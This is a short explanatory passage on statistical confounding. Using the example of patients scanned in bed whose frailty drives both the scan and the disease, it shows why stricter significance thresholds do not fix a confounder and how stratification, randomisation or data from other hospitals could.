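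A stricter threshold removes the coincidences but not the confounder. If the researchers divide the 5% threshold by the number of features, they will probably accept none of the 1,000 unrelated ones. But the feature for being scanned in bed will still pass about three-quarters of the time, and a larger sample makes it more likely to pass. With a few thousand patients, it will pass almost every time.

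If the hospitals recorded frailty, the researchers could compare frail patients only with each other, and the gap would disappear. Holland and colleagues adjusted their hospital data in this way, but this works only for factors that somebody has measured. If nobody recorded frailty, the researchers could choose at random which patients to scan in bed. Both groups would then contain a similar share of frail patients, and about 20% of each group would develop the disease.

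Data from a different population could also expose the problem, but only if they come from a hospital where the decision to scan a patient in bed doesn't depend on the patient's health. If it depended on which room was free, for example, the data would show no gap. Data from another hospital that scans its frail patients in bed would confirm the mistake. To know which kind of hospital to look for, someone must first suspect that health affects the decision.
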